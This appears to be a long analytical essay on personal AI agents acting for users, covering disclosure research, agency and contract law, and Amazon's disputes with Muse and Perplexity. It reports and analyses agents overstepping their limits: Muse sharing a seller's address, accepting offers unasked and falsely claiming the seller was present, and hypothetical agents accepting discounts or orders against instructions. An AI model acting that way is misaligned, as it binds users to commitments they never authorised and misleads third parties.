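If an agent writes to a teacher for a pupil's mother and introduces itself as an agent, the teacher won't think the mother wrote the message. She can forgive a clumsy sentence or ask to hear from the mother directly. But she can't tell how much the agent is allowed to agree to, or whether the mother will read her answer. If she adds that the boy has seemed unhappy lately, she probably thinks she is telling his parent. People may also expect good manners from an agent. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes an agent called Liv, whose owner's friend was hurt that Liv hadn't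 reacted to a photo of her baby.

When an agent handles a conversation alone, its user may know less about what was said than the recipient does. Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage in New York, told Mint that Muse helped sell his bed and mattress by talking to the buyer on Facebook Marketplace without involving him. That seems a sensible way to sell a used bed, though Mint didn't report whether the buyer knew an agent was writing. In a longer exchange, an early misunderstanding can affect every later message before the user sees any of them, and the agent may make promises that bind the user. Some assistants on WhatsApp also pass part of the work to human staff, so both the user and the recipient may be unsure whether a person is typing.

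### A birthday party and a courier

Shalini Dinesh, who lives in Austin, let Muse coordinate her son's 13th birthday party at a paintball venue. According to Mint, Muse texted each parent a release form, explained what the children should wear, and looked for restaurants that could deliver food suited to the guests' allergies. But it mistook two invited children with the same first name for one child, and listed only one as coming. It also recognised only clear acceptances and refusals, so it missed replies like "Oh great, see you there".

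Dinesh checked and corrected the list, so the mistakes caused no harm. If she hadn't, one child might have arrived to find he had no place, and a merged entry might not have shown which child had an allergy. The parents weren't at fault, because they answered a text about a party the way people normally do. An agent that can process only a plain yes or no makes them adapt to software they never chose. Muse could have used the parents' phone numbers to tell the children apart and shown Dinesh any reply it couldn't classify.

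In a case from Bengaluru, a personal-assistant service disrupted a delivery worker's job. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant, asked Faff, which runs on WhatsApp, to book a courier. Mint reports that the request led to bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and so many phone calls that the delivery worker begged Sanjeed to stop them, saying, "It's calling me every single minute, and I can't do my work."

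This is a single case, and Faff's account is missing, but it could plausibly happen again. An agent can call a courier all afternoon with almost no effort from its user, whereas a person would get bored or embarrassed. The worker couldn't just ignore a customer's calls, and he had to find the person behind them to make them stop.

An agent should therefore have a limit on how often it contacts any one person, after which it checks with its user. It should also obey a recipient who tells it to stop. Recipients normally have no authority over someone else's agent, so the courier couldn't have told Faff to cancel the booking. But he could refuse further calls, because Sanjeed had no authority over the courier's time.

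### What the experiments found

Research on automated personal messages began with much simpler tools. *Laila is in a Meeting* (2022) tested an agent that used a phone's sensors to estimate whether its owner was available and sent automatic replies with some information about the owner's situation. Many of the 12 participants in the two-week study found it useful for signalling that they were busy, with some caveats, and some changed how they used their phones. The study suggests what living with such an agent is like, but it was too small and short to show how one affects a friendship.

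A larger experiment showed that using AI and being suspected of using it can have opposite effects. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly assigned who could use Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that the sender picks with a tap. Participants couldn't see whether their partner had them, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the replies separately from the effect of suspicion.

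Hohenstein and colleagues found that the more participants suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less affiliation they felt. Actual use improved both ratings. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22), so some people were rated lower for help they hadn't used. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did (a difference of 0.35 standard deviations). The benefit of actual use therefore probably came from the cheerful tone of Google's suggestions. A person still chose each reply, and only about one message in seven was a suggestion, so this use differs greatly from having an agent write everything.

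Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested messages written entirely by AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, which was either a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a job applicant's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. Participants told that Alex had generated the whole message with AI thought much less of him than those told that he had written it himself (*d* = 1.69, a very large effect). Participants told nothing about AI thought as highly of him as those told that he had written it himself.

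Another group learned only that Alex might have used AI. To estimate how suspicious this made them, Zhu and Molnar treated their impression as a weighted average,

*I*ᵤ = (1 − *p*) *I*ₕ + *p* *I*ₐ,

where *I*ₕ is the impression of a sender known to have written the message, *I*ₐ that of a sender known to have used AI, and *p* the probability that readers give to AI. With average scores of 0.13 for the uncertain group, 0.39 for the human message and −0.94 for the AI message, *p* comes to about 19%. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. The data are from November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since. Even so, they show why a user may prefer her agent to write in her name and say nothing. She gets full credit for the message until somebody finds out.

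### Why thanks and apologies suffer most

AI involvement harms some kinds of message more than others. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues showed 280 people a message that John, a fictional acquaintance, had sent after a neighbourhood event. Half saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of it. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

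| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies are about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for boasts and blame could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label weakens a message as evidence about its sender, whether the message reflects well or badly on them. In a separate study of 119 people, they asked how likely a warm person (*w*) and a cold person (*c*) would be to write as John did, and calculated *w*/(*w* + *c*). A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence about his warmth. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blame message rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but the change wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is stronger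 for kind messages than for unkind ones.

A 2022 study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Khadpe's team, found the same pattern for condolences as for thanks. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had written an apology with AI's help. The effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the text or corrected the grammar.

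In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) gave 261 people in Japan texts of 18 kinds and asked for their opinion of the writer. They then told the readers what share of the text AI had supposedly written, from none to all, though it had written almost all of every text. Opinions fell as the stated share rose. Ratings of how caring and likable the writer seemed fell about half a point more per question for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia entry. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after being told that AI had written a tenth of it.

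Agents may also write to each other. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested emotional posts after AI systems had passed them along. Readers found these versions much less genuine than the originals, with ratings falling from 5.25 to 3.72 for milder posts (*d* = 0.97) and from 6.02 to 4.74 for intense ones (*d* = 0.87). If the sales manager's agent writes to a friend's agent, which then summarises the message, the friend may get the facts but little of the feeling.

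*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, links negative reactions less to AI itself than to the belief that the sender has outsourced personal effort. This may explain why most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took someone else's use of AI in a relationship as a sign of effort, though a few found it insincere. One was moved nearly to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. Her mother had used AI to think harder about her, whereas Alex had used it to avoid writing. The interviewees had all used AI for such advice themselves, which probably also made them more sympathetic.

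Most of these results come from invented scenarios, so they measure first impressions of strangers. A friend of twenty years has better evidence of someone's character than one labelled thank-you note. None of the experiments tested an agent that sends personal messages its user has never read. If readers are judging effort, they would probably react more strongly to those messages.

### The case for delegation

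Experiments on disclosure usually compare the same message with and without a label, but in ordinary life the alternative to an agent's message is often a late message or none. A parent who hasn't answered three invitations would do better to let an agent accept them than to leave the hosts guessing. Jesse Levey, a start-up founder with three children, told Mint that his children's activities involve texts, WhatsApp, email, calendars and perhaps 65 different apps. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested that he hire a part-time household manager. Few families can afford one, so most must either use an agent or do the work in their spare time.

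AI can help someone writing in a second language by removing mistakes that would distract from what she means. Readers react more mildly to translation, which suggests that they accept this help as long as the thoughts are hers. A disabled user may have an even stronger case for using AI. Someone who types by moving her eyes may need a minute to write a single sentence. Readers who take her use of AI as a sign of laziness are wrong, because choosing and correcting a draft may take her as much effort as another person puts into a whole letter.

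Recipients can also judge the use of AI charitably. Khadpe and colleagues asked people why John had used AI. Of the 145 explanations, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 reflected badly on his character.

Language barriers and disabilities are good reasons to let an agent draft messages, since the user can still decide what each message means. They are weaker reasons to let it send messages she hasn't read. The main argument for letting it do so is overload, because reading every draft takes time too.

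### Where delegation should stop

Agents can act most independently when they arrange logistics. A teacher who needs to reschedule a meeting with a pupil's mother doesn't mind who proposes Tuesday, so the mother's agent can handle that conversation alone, provided it limits its messages and passes on anything unexpected. If the agent is about to postpone the same meeting for the third time, the mother should write herself, because by then the teacher is wondering whether she cares.

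Before an agent sends a courtesy message, a useful test is whether the recipient would mind learning that no human had thought about it. An agent can confirm that a file has arrived and add "thanks", but it shouldn't thank a neighbour who sat with the user's father in hospital, because the neighbour will take the note as evidence that the user noticed and was grateful. Most birthday greetings also fail the test, and they mean nothing if an agent sends them to everyone in the address book.

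In a conflict, an agent can help most before anything is sent. It can point out that a reply sounds angrier than the user intends, or suggest waiting until morning. An agent that works openly might also calm things down, since research by Hohenstein and Jung found that when AI had helped with the messages, recipients held senders less responsible for a conversation that went badly. That finding is also a reason for caution, because a user could let her agent blame someone and avoid answering for it. The agent shouldn't argue on its own, because it might concede something or make the quarrel worse. If the user owes someone an apology, the decision to apologise and the account of what she did should come from her.

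For intimate messages, an agent should usually give advice and leave the writing to the user. If a husband learns that his wife's agent wrote her reply to his bad news, he loses what he wanted from the reply, however well it reads. But if a user can't write without help, her agent can draft even a love letter, because she still chooses what to say.

People should take more care when using an agent to write to someone they have power over. Suppose the sales manager has to tell a junior colleague that his accounts are slipping. He can't easily ask whether she wrote the feedback, and it may affect his pay. Her agent can turn her notes into clear paragraphs, but she should form the judgement herself, check every example and be able to discuss it with him the same afternoon. The agent should never send feedback that she hasn't read. Teachers are in a similar position with parents. *Standard-Anchored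 Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* points out that a teacher speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment in the message. The junior colleague's use of an agent to answer his manager is less worrying because he bears most of the risk himself.

### What to tell the recipient

A general label such as "written with AI" is honest but not very informative, because it covers both a letter in which AI corrected a comma and one that nobody read before it was sent. When an agent writes to a teacher on behalf of a pupil's mother, the teacher needs to know whether the mother has seen the message, whether she will see the reply, and what the agent may agree to. The agent can explain most of this by writing, "I'm an AI agent arranging this for Leo's mother, and she'll see your answer."

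A draft that the user has read and approved normally needs no label, unless the reader is judging the writing itself. This way, a disabled user doesn't have to explain her disability in every email. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) compared light use of AI to asking a friend for ideas, but another thought admissions officers had a right to know whether an applicant could spell and structure a sentence.

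An agent that sends messages the user hasn't read, or carries on a conversation for the user, should identify itself at the start. Users may resist this because recipients may think less of them. But if a user would be embarrassed to admit that an agent wrote a message, such as a condolence note, she probably should have written it herself.

The law only partly helps recipients. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This seems to cover an agent that negotiates the sale of a bed with a buyer. It fits less well when the agent drafts a message and the user sends it, because the recipient is then dealing with the user. California's law on bots, as passed in 2018, forbids people to mislead others about a bot's artificial identity in order to make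 a sale or influence a vote. But it defines a bot as an account whose activity comes almost entirely from software, so it may not cover an agent that sometimes writes from its user's account. Neither law clearly requires a parent to disclose that an agent wrote a text about a birthday party.

### Recipients' messages in someone else's memory

Telling people that an agent is in a chat doesn't settle what it may do with their messages. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* argues that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process messages. Its first author built an agent called Liv, put it into his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months, and added twelve interviews with group members to his own observations. This is one builder's account of his own friends, so it can't show how common their misunderstandings are, but it explains them well.

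People who know ChatGPT expect an assistant's memory to be about the user and visible to them. The mother who was hurt when Liv didn't react to her baby's photo couldn't see whether Liv had saved the photo to its owner's store.

Perisclaw, an Indian start-up, is building an assistant that works inside WhatsApp and draws on the full context of its users' conversations, Mint reports. This would help users find forgotten plans and promises, but the assistant would also draw on messages written by other people, in one-to-one chats as well as in groups.

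People have always kept letters and searched old email without asking the sender's permission, and it is largely reasonable for an agent to do the same with one-to-one messages. If every correspondent had to agree first, an agent could hardly open an inbox. But an agent can also combine a friend's remark from March with a message from June and use both in a reply to a third person. A fair compromise would let it read ordinary messages for the task at hand, but store details about other people's health, troubles or children only if those people agree.

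In a group chat, it is practical to ask the other members for permission, and the user should do so before she adds the agent. One enthusiastic member can't consent for the others, because people differ in how much exposure they accept. In Guo and colleagues' study of privacy boundaries, participants with a low need for privacy accepted an estimated 25% of the messages that fully identified another person, and those with a high need accepted 15%. If anyone objects, the user should not add the agent, since the objector's only other choice would be to leave her friends' chat.

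Even when everyone in a group chat agrees to have the agent there, it should read only the messages addressed to it unless the group wants more. Any member should be able to see what the agent has stored about them and have it deleted without going through the agent's owner.

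## Purchases, promises and contracts

An agent that answers messages can create obligations. Suppose Dana, the buyer at Halden, writes that her company will renew for two years if it gets 12% off. The sales manager, who can offer at most 10%, asks her agent to acknowledge the email. It replies from her work account, "Agreed, 12% it is." The manager hadn't authorised the agent to agree to any discount, and 12% was above her own limit, but her employer may still have to honour it.

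### When a message binds someone

Dana can probably rely on the sales manager's apparent authority, but not on her actual authority, which depends on what the company told the manager. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, apparent authority exists when the other side reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The company gave the manager her title and email address, and let her quote prices to Halden for years. Dana has no reason to suspect a 10% limit. If the company had told Dana about the limit, her belief in the manager's authority would no longer be reasonable.

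The authority in question belongs to the sales manager, and the software only made it appear that she had written. An agent can't create apparent authority by its own claims. If Dana received a message from an unknown address stating that it came from the company's AI agent, her belief would be based on that statement and not on anything the company did.

A principal can ratify an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards, in words or by conduct. The deal is then as binding as if she had authorised it at the start. She normally has to know the material facts, and she has to accept the whole deal, so the company can't keep Halden's two-year commitment and charge the old price. Ratification matters for personal agents because users often discover a deal late. A user who finds an unwanted order and lets the seller deliver it may have ratified it, so she should object as soon as she learns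 of it.

The third doctrine concerns the undisclosed principal, someone whose involvement the other side has no notice of. When an agent has several accounts, its choice of mailbox can affect who owes money under this doctrine. Suppose the sales manager has permission to book a caterer for a customer lunch, and her agent books one from her private mailbox. The caterer thinks he is dealing with a private customer. Under section 6.03, she and the company are both parties to the contract, unless its terms exclude the company. The caterer can therefore bill her, and she has to recover the money from her employer.

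When a personal agent makes a deal, the other side is more often unaware of the software than of the user it acts for, who is the principal. The doctrine of the undisclosed principal doesn't address this, but it hardly needs to, since the other side already knows that the user is the party to the deal.

### What the law on electronic contracts adds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to initiate or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. A user therefore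 can't escape a contract merely by showing that she was asleep when her agent agreed to it.

Section 14 leaves open whose program it was and what the parties agreed. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the commentary includes the acts of her electronic agent. Ordinary contract law governs what the parties agreed. The drafters had fairly simple programs in mind, but they foresaw software that learns and acts autonomously, and left courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" to include it. A personal agent that writes its own replies probably falls within that definition.

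Section 10's rule on errors lets an individual undo a transaction that resulted from her own mistake in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The rule protects, for example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page.

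Section 10 doesn't fit a user whose own agent made the mistake. If her agent wrongly accepts an offer from a human supplier, the other side has no electronic agent, which the section requires. If it orders the wrong item from an automated shop, the program made the error, but the section covers an error "made by the individual". A lawyer could argue that the agent's mistake counts as hers, as its other acts do, but most shops show a confirmation page, which would defeat the claim anyway.

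She then has to rely on the general law of mistake. US courts may release someone from a contract that she alone misunderstood if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier should suspect a mistake if he receives an order at ten times his list price, but a prompt acceptance of his normal price gives him no reason to.

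Automated deals also raise the question of whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew and intended, and upheld the trades. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody at Meta or Anthropic decides how an agent will answer a particular supplier. With a language model, a court would have to look at the user who gave the instruction, and she may have known nothing.

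### Is the software a tool or an agent?

All these results treat the software as the user's tool and not as a legal agent, as the Restatement's commentary does. Some scholars think the tool theory is too hard on users. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposed treating such software as a legal agent without necessarily making it a legal person. The user would then be responsible for deals within the software's actual or apparent authority, and the other party would bear some of the risk of bizarre deals. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) would have courts judge AI by objective standards of behaviour, because it has no intentions to examine, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but this would help an injured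 supplier only if someone gave the software money to pay compensation.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations' trade-law commission, contains a more modest rule. An automated act normally counts as the act of whoever uses the system. But the other party can't rely on the act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This seems the best of the proposals for personal agents, because it protects ordinary sellers and stops opportunistic ones from exploiting an obviously malfunctioning agent.

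In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed a customer through the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told the man, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

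The Air Canada ruling is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the chatbot in the case hadn't made a contract. The ruling doesn't make everyone answerable for their AI, though people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal's reasoning also depended on the airline's position. Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own site and knew the correct policy, so it could have checked the answers. Customers had good reason to trust those answers. A parent with a Muse subscription didn't build her agent and can't test it, and she often deals with businesses that know far more than she does. A court might therefore expect less care from her than from an airline, but she would still struggle to argue that her agent is a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

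### A kitchen bought from the office

Suppose the sales manager is renovating her kitchen. During a lunch break, she used her work account to ask a supplier for a quotation, so the whole exchange is in that account. The supplier offers cabinets for $18,400. She tells her agent to find out whether he can go lower. The agent instead replies to him, "That price works for us. Please go ahead," above a signature with her job title and the company's logo.

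The supplier received a message that looks like a plain acceptance. If he understood that she was buying for her own home, the contract is probably with her personally. The agent had no permission to accept, but the supplier couldn't see her instruction, and she had given the agent an account that made its messages look like hers. This isn't strictly apparent authority, because he thought he was writing to her and had no belief about any agent. A court could still hold her to the contract by attributing the message to her or by ruling that she can't deny it after he relied on it.

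The supplier would find it much harder to hold her employer to the order. The company never wanted a kitchen, so there is no actual authority. To show apparent authority, he would need to point to something the company did that made him think it was the customer. A company email address and a logo are some evidence of that, but her title is in sales, not purchasing, and delivery to a private address should make him ask who the customer is. He would have a stronger case if the order were for an office kitchen and she had bought from him for the company before.

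If he reasonably thought "us" meant the company, but the company isn't bound, he may still have a claim against her, because someone who purports to contract for another generally warrants that she has the authority to do so. Using the work account is therefore unlikely to free her from the deal, and it may cause problems with her employer.

Several records could decide the dispute:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
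|---|---|
| The email thread as the supplier saw it | Whether he could reasonably read the reply as an acceptance, and from whom |
| The name and delivery address on the quotation | Whether he expected a private customer or a company |
| Earlier orders from the company | Whether it had given him reason to trust orders from her |
| The deposit | Who paid, and whether the payer knew what it was for |
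| Her chat with the agent and the agent's log | What she authorised and who or what wrote the reply |
| The time of her first objection | Whether she ratified the deal, and what he had already spent |

The chat with the agent matters less to the supplier's claim than she might hope, since he never saw it. It would matter more if she sought compensation from the provider or had to explain herself to her employer. If the accounts department pays the deposit thinking it is for office furniture, the company hasn't ratified the purchase, because it didn't know the facts. The company's position is weaker if her manager knows the facts and lets the payment stand.

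She could avoid most of this by writing to the supplier within the hour, before he cuts any wood. He may well release her. If the agent had introduced itself and said it could ask about prices but not accept them, he would have had no acceptance to rely on.

### Muse sells a bed and a keyboard

Muse sold Jatin Sandilya's bed without his involvement, and the sale shows why such arrangements often cause no legal trouble. Mint covers the sale in one sentence, based on Sandilya's own account, and doesn't report the price or what limits he had set. But he describes the sale as a success. Even if Muse exceeded its authority, he could ratify the deal by handing over the bed and keeping the money, and the buyer would still get the bed.

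Another Marketplace sale went worse. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a keyboard for CA$15. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes how Muse told a buyer named Usman that the keyboard was available, agreed on a price and gave him Robb's address. Usman came with his wife and daughter and wrote that he had arrived. Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the arrangement. Usman had thought he was talking to Robb. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, he waited from about 9:15 to 9:38 p.m. and left a negative rating.

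Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with buyers, and that it accepted low offers without asking him. NDTV Profit points out that neither his description nor his screenshots explain why the agent acted as it did. It is also unclear what permissions he accepted when he switched it on. There is still a strong case that Usman had a contract, because Robb had put the keyboard on sale, Muse agreed on a price through Robb's account, and Usman, a stranger, had no way to tell who was typing.

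The contract is not much use to Usman, because a CA$15 keyboard isn't worth suing over. He lost an evening, and a false statement that the seller was at home made him waste more of it. People commonly rely on personal agents' promises that they have no practical way to enforce. If an agent promises a teacher two trays of cakes for the school fair, no court will enforce the promise, but the teacher will plan around the cakes. The user has to keep the promise or withdraw it in time, so she needs to know about it.

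Providers have begun to limit what their agents can commit users to. The Indian Express reports that Claude Duet needs the user's approval for each purchase and is not allowed to move money between accounts. Robb had to set his own rule for Muse afterwards, telling it to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

### Amazon shuts out Muse

A seller can also refuse to deal with an agent. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store on the evening of 20 September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Users who sent Muse there saw a notice saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, according to Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

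Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, scrapes account data and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's earlier claim, from its launch announcement, that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them "without seeing them". Both companies' claims about credentials could be true, since a password that the model can't read is still on Meta's systems.

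The security case deserves some weight even if Meta stores passwords well. Muse can open a user's order history on request, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, and that history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. A shop that looks for fraud in how customers browse will find it harder to detect when software does the browsing. If an agent orders the wrong dishwasher, Amazon handles the return. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that should be able to decide whether a delivery app takes orders for it. The comparison is partly fair, but a delivery app is a business that lists the restaurant's food, whereas Muse acts for a person who already has an Amazon account.

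Amazon has commercial reasons as well. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable dishwasher doesn't look at sponsored listings. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents while building its own shopping assistant, Rufus. A shop may lawfully want to protect its income, but that motive is a reason to be more sceptical when it says that only security is at stake. However, Amazon's own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon is asking Meta for transparency that it says it already provides.

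### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case concerns a different agent, the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, by continuing after Amazon had told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

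On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". So the same idea that makes users responsible for their agents' deals let them use an agent to shop on Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

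The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that it depended on how the Assistant worked. The software took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Muse, Grok Bot and Claude Duet all browse from computers in the cloud, so the same reasoning may not protect their makers. The court also left claims in contract and tort open, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, who agreed to Amazon's terms, if Perplexity isn't liable.

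Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but it left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers, Constantin reports. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The software may connect to Amazon differently on those devices, though that is a guess. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity or its users broke the law.

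### May users delegate whatever they may do themselves?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, defend a qualified version of the user's side. They argue that if someone may search, compare and buy in her own account, the law should let her choose software to do it for her. They call this a delegation right. She can revoke the delegation at any time, and the agent acts as her representative, not as a new account holder, and can do nothing that she couldn't do herself. The right doesn't cover defeating security checks, ignoring rate limits or exposing other people's data.

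The economic argument is that an agent company has to invest in making its software work on a platform before it earns anything there. If the platform can shut the company out at will, it can wait until the money is spent and then demand a large share of the gains. The company foresees this and invests too little, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. In an invented example, automated shopping creates 6 units of value when the user, the agent company and the platform cooperate. If the platform can veto the shopping, no smaller group can create any value, and each party gets 2. If the user and the agent company have a right to proceed without the platform's cooperation, and could create 4 that way, they get about 2.67 each and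 the platform gets about 0.67. An agent company that must first spend 2.5 on adapting its software would invest in the second case but not in the first, although the total value exceeds that cost in both.

An unconditional right of access also creates problems, because the agent company doesn't bear all the harm from fraud, overloaded servers or leaked data and so will spend too little on preventing them. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", in which an agent gets protected access if it meets verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, audit records and limited data use. The platform may refuse any other agent. In their simulations, this can do better than full control by either side, but the parameters are illustrative and don't measure any real dispute.

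Zhang and Xu's argument is weakest where it moves from what a user may do to what she may delegate. A gym member may swim, but she can't send a friend in her place, because the gym sold the membership to her alone. Amazon can argue that its accounts work the same way, and its conditions of use support this. The argument is more a reason to change the rules than a reading of the current ones. It is a good proposal, since a platform would be expected to justify refusing a safe agent but could still shut out a dangerous one. Much would depend on who sets the certification standard, because if Amazon did, it could use certification as another way to veto agents.

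Until the rules change, a user can give her agent permission only on her own behalf, not the shop's. If she asks it to buy a dishwasher from Amazon and it encounters the notice, it should stop and tell her, so that she can order the machine herself or choose another shop. Disguising its browser to get past the block would put her account at risk to save her about five minutes of work.

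## Work the agent starts without being asked

Personal agents look for work that nobody has given them, and some users value this highly. Saumya Saxena, who works for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in Bengaluru, told Mint that Instinct found a tax notice in his email, worked out that he hadn't completed a reconciliation, asked for his credentials and closed the matter. He said he would have paid a chartered accountant to do this.

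This is one satisfied user's account, and Mint doesn't report what Instinct filed or whether Saxena read it first. Still, it shows the appeal of an agent that acts without being asked, since a user who has overlooked a notice won't ask for help with it.

Saxena could have refused when Instinct asked for his credentials. But sharing a password gives an agent permission to sign in, and doesn't clearly give it permission to submit anything to the tax office. A careful accountant would show him the figures first. Criminals also send fake tax notices, so a user should check that a notice is genuine before sharing a login because of it. Harshit Jain, a software engineer whose referral brought 177 people to Instinct, gives AI tools no credentials and uses the agent only with public information, so under his limits it would never have found Saxena's notice.

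### The background-check cycle

In a background check, the agent inspects connected services without a new instruction from the user. A timer or an event, such as an incoming email, starts the check. The harness then runs the model, which reads some of those services and judges whether anything there matters to the user. Depending on that judgment, the agent stays silent, notifies the user, prepares a draft or acts.

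Routines follow a similar cycle, but the user authorizes them more clearly. In Grok Bot, a routine is a saved instruction, such as to prepare a briefing every weekday at eight, that the Bot carries out on a schedule or after an event. The user has decided what the Bot should do and when. In a background check, the provider sets the timing and the model decides what to look for, so the only permission may be the general consent the user gave when she connected the app.

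Suppose a timer starts the sales manager's agent at seven in the morning. It opens her mail and finds a question from Halden, a school form due on Friday and a letter from the clinic. She connected the mailbox to let the agent find bookings, so just opening the clinic's letter may exceed its mandate. Without an instruction from her, the agent then has to guess what matters to her. If it decides that the letter is urgent, the words "Your scan result has arrived" may appear on her phone while it lies on the table in a sales meeting. Drafting a reply to Halden does little harm, but if the agent sends the reply, it speaks for her company without her permission.

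If the agent stays silent, she cannot tell what it read, what it saved to memory or whether it missed the school form, so silence is less safe than it looks.

Cursor warns against routines that respond to "every new message" because they create noise, use up the plan's allowance and act on irrelevant input. Such routines also let anyone who has the user's address start her agent.

### Limits in current products

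Dots, Duet and Grok Bot all read connected services without a fresh request, but their makers limit different parts of the cycle.

| Agent | What starts the work | What it may do unasked | What people can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | A background research feature | Read connected apps, without sending messages, changing content or controlling a browser or computer | Which actions need approval |
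| Claude Duet | A check every few hours | Prepare a daily briefing and message the user; it checks with her before acting on her behalf | How often it messages her, and on what topics |
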